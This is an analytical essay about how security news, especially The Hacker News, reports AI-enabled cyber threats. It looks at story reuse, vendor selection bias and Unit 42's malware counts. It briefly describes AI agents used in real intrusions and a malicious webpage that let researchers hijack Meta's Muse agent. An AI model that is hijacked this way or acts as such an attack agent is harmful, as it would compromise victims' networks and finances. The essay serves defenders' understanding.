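Publishing quickly also helps defenders. Cherepanov told Bloomberg Law that ESET shares information about new threats so that organisations can update their defences. According to Raz, no major antivirus product had detected the NYU prototype. If criminals had written it, waiting a week to trace its origin could have left companies exposed. The publicity also gave the NYU team a reason to contact ESET, so early publication helped to correct the story.

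But reports that credit their source can still all depend on the same one. ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware* and Tom's Hardware's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* both printed the ESET sentence that THN had used about what PromptLock's scripts could do. On 28 August, ThaiCERT, Thailand's government response team, relayed the finding in its notice *PromptLock* (2025). All four reports named ESET and none added independent evidence, so a reader who saw them all might have thought the finding was better confirmed than it was.

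Corrections don't spread as reliably. Google's November report listed PromptLock among examples of malware that uses AI, and The Hacker News repeated the list in its PROMPTFLUX story. The story labelled PromptLock a proof of concept but didn't mention NYU, although the site had identified the researchers in an update two months earlier.

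## Do these stories shape how the industry sees AI threats?

These stories probably shape how the industry sees AI threats to some degree, but the evidence can't show how much. There is good reason to believe that security staff see the stories, and some evidence that other people reuse them. The evidence that they change what security staff believe or buy is indirect, and none of the studies and surveys discussed here isolates the effect of Lakshmanan or of THN.

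### Who sees the stories

THN's claim of 50 million readers a year may be too high, but a story there can reach far more people than the report behind it. For example, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (2026), by Dekel and Fakterman of Unit 42, had 9,448 views less than two weeks after publication, according to a counter in the page's code. THN's pages don't show view counts, so outsiders can't tell how many people open a story by Lakshmanan and how many see only its headline.

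### Who reuses them

Some companies use THN as a source of recent warnings. SCC's *Threat Pulse August Vol.1* (2026), a bulletin from an IT services company, links to a THN story about a flaw that attackers were exploiting in N-able's N-central software. It also links to one about more than 250 web domains involved in ClickFix, a trick that gets people to run malicious commands on their own computers. Neither story is about AI, and Lakshmanan may not have written them.

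The website that copied THN's story about PROMPTFLUX did reuse an AI story, and its readers got Google's claims without Marcus Hutchins's objections.

Citations in reference works would be stronger evidence because other people build on such works, which include MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and the threat reports of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It is unclear how often they cite Lakshmanan's AI stories. A citation could still overstate his influence if the finding came from a vendor and THN only supplied a convenient link to it.

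Vendors also reuse coverage as a sign of recognition. Silent Push, a threat intelligence company, has a web page under Lakshmanan's name that lists ten of his stories from March to May 2025. They include reports on US sanctions against Funnull, a company tied to romance scams, and on about 200 domains linked to the Raspberry Robin malware. Only two of the headlines mention AI, and both are from weekly recaps that cover many other subjects.

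The headlines don't show whether each story reports Silent Push's own research or mentions the company in passing. A potential customer could still take the list as an endorsement by an independent journalist. When a company displays a story that only relays its own finding, the finding looks better established even though nobody has added evidence.

### What security chiefs believe and buy

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, surveyed security chiefs at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Their most common worry, chosen by 55 percent, was AI-accelerated attacks outpacing their team's response. They also ranked AI for security operations as their top initiative for 2027, according to an essay in The Hacker News.

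These figures show concern and an intention to spend, but not what caused either. Security chiefs also learn about AI attacks from salespeople, government warnings, colleagues and their own incidents. The source of the figures matters too, because a16z invests in technology companies, and the essay, which argues for giving AI agents more authority in security work, reads like a company contribution.

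Buyers can also influence the companies that write the reports. In a 2026 interview for Unit 42, Andy Piazza, its senior director of threat intelligence, said market demand for "AI impact" was driving a hype cycle. He saw early signs that attackers were adopting AI but didn't think organisations needed to redesign their defences yet. If buyers already want to hear about AI, vendors will write more about it and THN will have more AI reports to choose from, even if its stories don't affect what buyers think.

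An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could show one group of security staff a THN story and another group the same story with figures on how common the attack is, then ask both how they would spend a fixed budget. That would test beliefs and intentions, though not actual purchases.

### How an attack becomes a story

Lakshmanan can choose only from the findings that reach him, and security companies have already narrowed these down. A company mostly sees attacks on its customers and on the systems its researchers watch. It describes some of these in free public reports and keeps other findings for subscribers. Lakshmanan and his editors pick from the public reports, and readers open some of the stories. An attack can drop out at any of these steps, so the number of stories about a type of attack is a poor guide to how often it happens.

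In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) argue that security companies publish free reports mainly to market their private reports and protection services. From public statements, earlier research and an interview with a researcher at a threat intelligence firm, they identified three features that make a public report more likely: an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker. They expected companies to underreport attacks on civil society groups, such as charities and activist organisations, because these groups rarely have much money to spend on security and attackers can often reach them with ordinary methods.

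The study covered 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the company reports, or 13 percent, discussed threats to civil society. Those threats were the main focus of 22 reports, a secondary focus of 30 and a passing mention in the other 30. Eight of the 629 company reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although by 2018 independent researchers had detected spyware infrastructure in 51 countries.

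The 13 percent alone doesn't prove a bias, because nobody knows what share of all attacks targets civil society. The paper's case study of APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, is more persuasive. Of 57 company reports on the group, only 15 mentioned civil society. Yet when the security company SecureWorks counted the targets of one APT28 phishing campaign, civil society made up 36 percent, second to the military at 41 percent. At least one company could detect these attacks, so it is harder to attribute the whole gap to a lack of customers among charities and journalists.

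The authors acknowledge that independent centres have their own bias, towards civil society, and that their counts can't rule out other explanations. But the findings support Maschmeyer's warning in Cybersecurity Dive that organisations that rely only on public threat reports see just part of the real activity.

The study doesn't cover AI or how reporters choose among the reports. If companies select AI attacks in the same way, the bias could be in the opposite direction, because AI is still an unusual technique. A phishing campaign written by a language model makes a more interesting report than an identical one written by a person. But a finished email may contain no trace of the model that wrote it, so companies will miss some uses of AI. We can't tell from the study which effect is larger.

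### What the headlines leave out

A headline can make a laboratory result look like an attack. The headline of Lakshmanan's ThreatsDay bulletin of 17 September 2026 in The Hacker News listed "Self-Rewriting Agents" first, ahead of 800 patched flaws and a series of SIM card frauds. The agents came from Irregular's research, as the item makes clear, but someone who saw only the headline could easily think criminals had released them.

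The Hacker News avoided the problem in a November headline, which said that a malicious webpage "Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse", Meta's personal AI agent. The article's opening paragraph called the work a laboratory demonstration.

Some stories also include the figures needed to judge how common a problem is. In July 2026, The Hacker News covered Unit 42's research on "phantom squatting", in which attackers register web addresses that AI models have invented. Unit 42 asked two models 685,339 questions about 913 brands and got 2.1 million links in reply. Threat intelligence sources had already flagged 13,229 of the links, about 0.6 percent, as malicious.

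### Unit 42's count of AI malware

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) is a broader attempt to measure prevalence. The researcher Sara McBroom started with the digital fingerprints of 405 files linked to AI, and Unit 42 searched for them in telemetry from customers of its parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Only 12 of the files, or 3 percent, had appeared on customers' computers. A partly overlapping search of files sent for automated analysis found about 15 to 20.

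Most of the rest never threatened those customers. The largest group was proof-of-concept code, including ransomware with a payment address that nobody could collect money from. That description fits PromptLock. Another group came from organisations testing their own defences, and a third was ordinary malware that used an AI product's name as bait.

The 12 files that did reach customers belonged to five malware families. Most were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think its developers partly wrote with a language model. Unit 42 counts seven versions in its text but lists fingerprints for eight, and the total is 12 only if there were eight. The most widespread file was a fake recipe app that appeared at more than 50 organisations and set off about 9,600 alerts. Unit 42 reported that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every file that reached a customer.

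The study is good evidence that a collection of AI malware samples is a poor measure of real attacks. A public database can contain hundreds of such samples, many of which had no victims.

Unit 42's study can't show how common AI-enabled attacks are now, mainly because its data are old. It came out on 25 August 2026, but its records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025. The study doesn't give the ages of the 405 files, and any created after June 2025 couldn't appear in those records, however widely attackers used them later.

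The 3 percent is also a share of files, not of attacks or victims, so the recipe app counts once despite reaching more than 50 organisations. A fingerprint matches only an exact copy, so changing a single character in one of the 405 files would have kept the altered copy out of the count. The collection rules, on the other hand, were loose enough to admit a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its filename, and one of the 12 files qualified only because it arrived alongside AI-themed bait. The study therefore doesn't give a reliable rate even for malware that uses AI.

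Unit 42 also has an interest in finding that existing products stop AI malware, because the company sells those products. But it can also profit from alarm. Its September case study of an AI-assisted attack lists a service called Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense among related products. Since the company could benefit from either conclusion, its commercial interest isn't a good reason to accept one report and reject the other.

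### Who covered the study

SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* appeared a day after the study. Eduard Kovacs reported the 12 files, the loose rules for including samples and the three groups of harmless or mislabelled ones. But he didn't mention that the telemetry ended in June 2025, so the headline makes a result from more than a year earlier sound current.

It is unclear whether Lakshmanan covered the study. An October 2026 copy of The Hacker News's Unit 42 topic page doesn't include it. But that page lists only three stories and omits other coverage of Unit 42 on the site, such as the first item in the September ThreatsDay bulletin. A late August roundup could also have included the study without the topic tag. The study's absence is therefore weak evidence that the site ignored it, and no evidence that Lakshmanan avoids reassuring findings.

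### Attacks that a malware count misses

Eight days after the malware study, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) described in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* how an intruder used autonomous AI agents to break into a company's network within hours. Unit 42 then published more cases. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) reported an operation that used custom malware and stole login credentials. *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (Unit 42, 2026) covered break-ins that used Cairn, a freely available framework for running AI agents. Its title mentions civil society, a small exception to the pattern Maschmeyer and his colleagues found.

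In the campaigns that Dekel and Fakterman tracked, the agents used standard hacking tools. This explains how the same company could find so little AI malware and still report serious AI-enabled attacks. An agent can run on the attacker's machine and send ordinary commands to the victim's network, so the victim's computers may never hold a file that anyone would classify as AI malware. A count of AI malware could also miss the criminals in Lakshmanan's stories about CyberXero and Aurora, who used AI programming assistants during their break-ins.

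THE Journal reached a compatible conclusion in *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), which covered research released around the Black Hat security conference in August. It reported that AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the methods defenders already faced. Familiar attacks can still overwhelm a security team if they arrive faster than the team can respond.

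Organisations other than Unit 42 also reported attacks. In November, Amazon's threat intelligence team found that suspected China-linked hackers had used AI agents to discover a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a server for labelling medical scans, and gain full control of a university's server. The Hacker News reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA then added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The listing is evidence that attackers used the flaw, but not that AI agents found it.

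India's CERT-In warned the same month that AI-assisted attacks had led to unauthorised payments at banks and financial companies. The attackers had changed business records and abused approval processes, which people can also do without AI. A search for malware wouldn't find this kind of harm either.

Some of the November reports overlap. Google named Cairn and ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing security with AI agents, among the systems attackers were using. Unit 42 had reported attacks with Cairn four days earlier. Amazon had moderate confidence that agents hunting for access keys to AI services ran on ARTEX, and Cloudflare's incident responders had seen ARTEX in a separate case. These companies have different customers and records, so their agreement is much better evidence than several news stories about a single report.

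The cases show that attackers use AI agents against real targets, but not how often. Amazon couldn't verify the key-hunting agents' own records of their results. Five of the 20 items in THN's AI listing for 15 to 24 November report attackers using AI in real operations, and two of those concern the MONAI Label flaw. That share reflects what THN chose to publish and how it tagged its stories. Estimating a rate would require companies that investigate break-ins to publish how many cases they handled, how many involved AI, and how they could tell.
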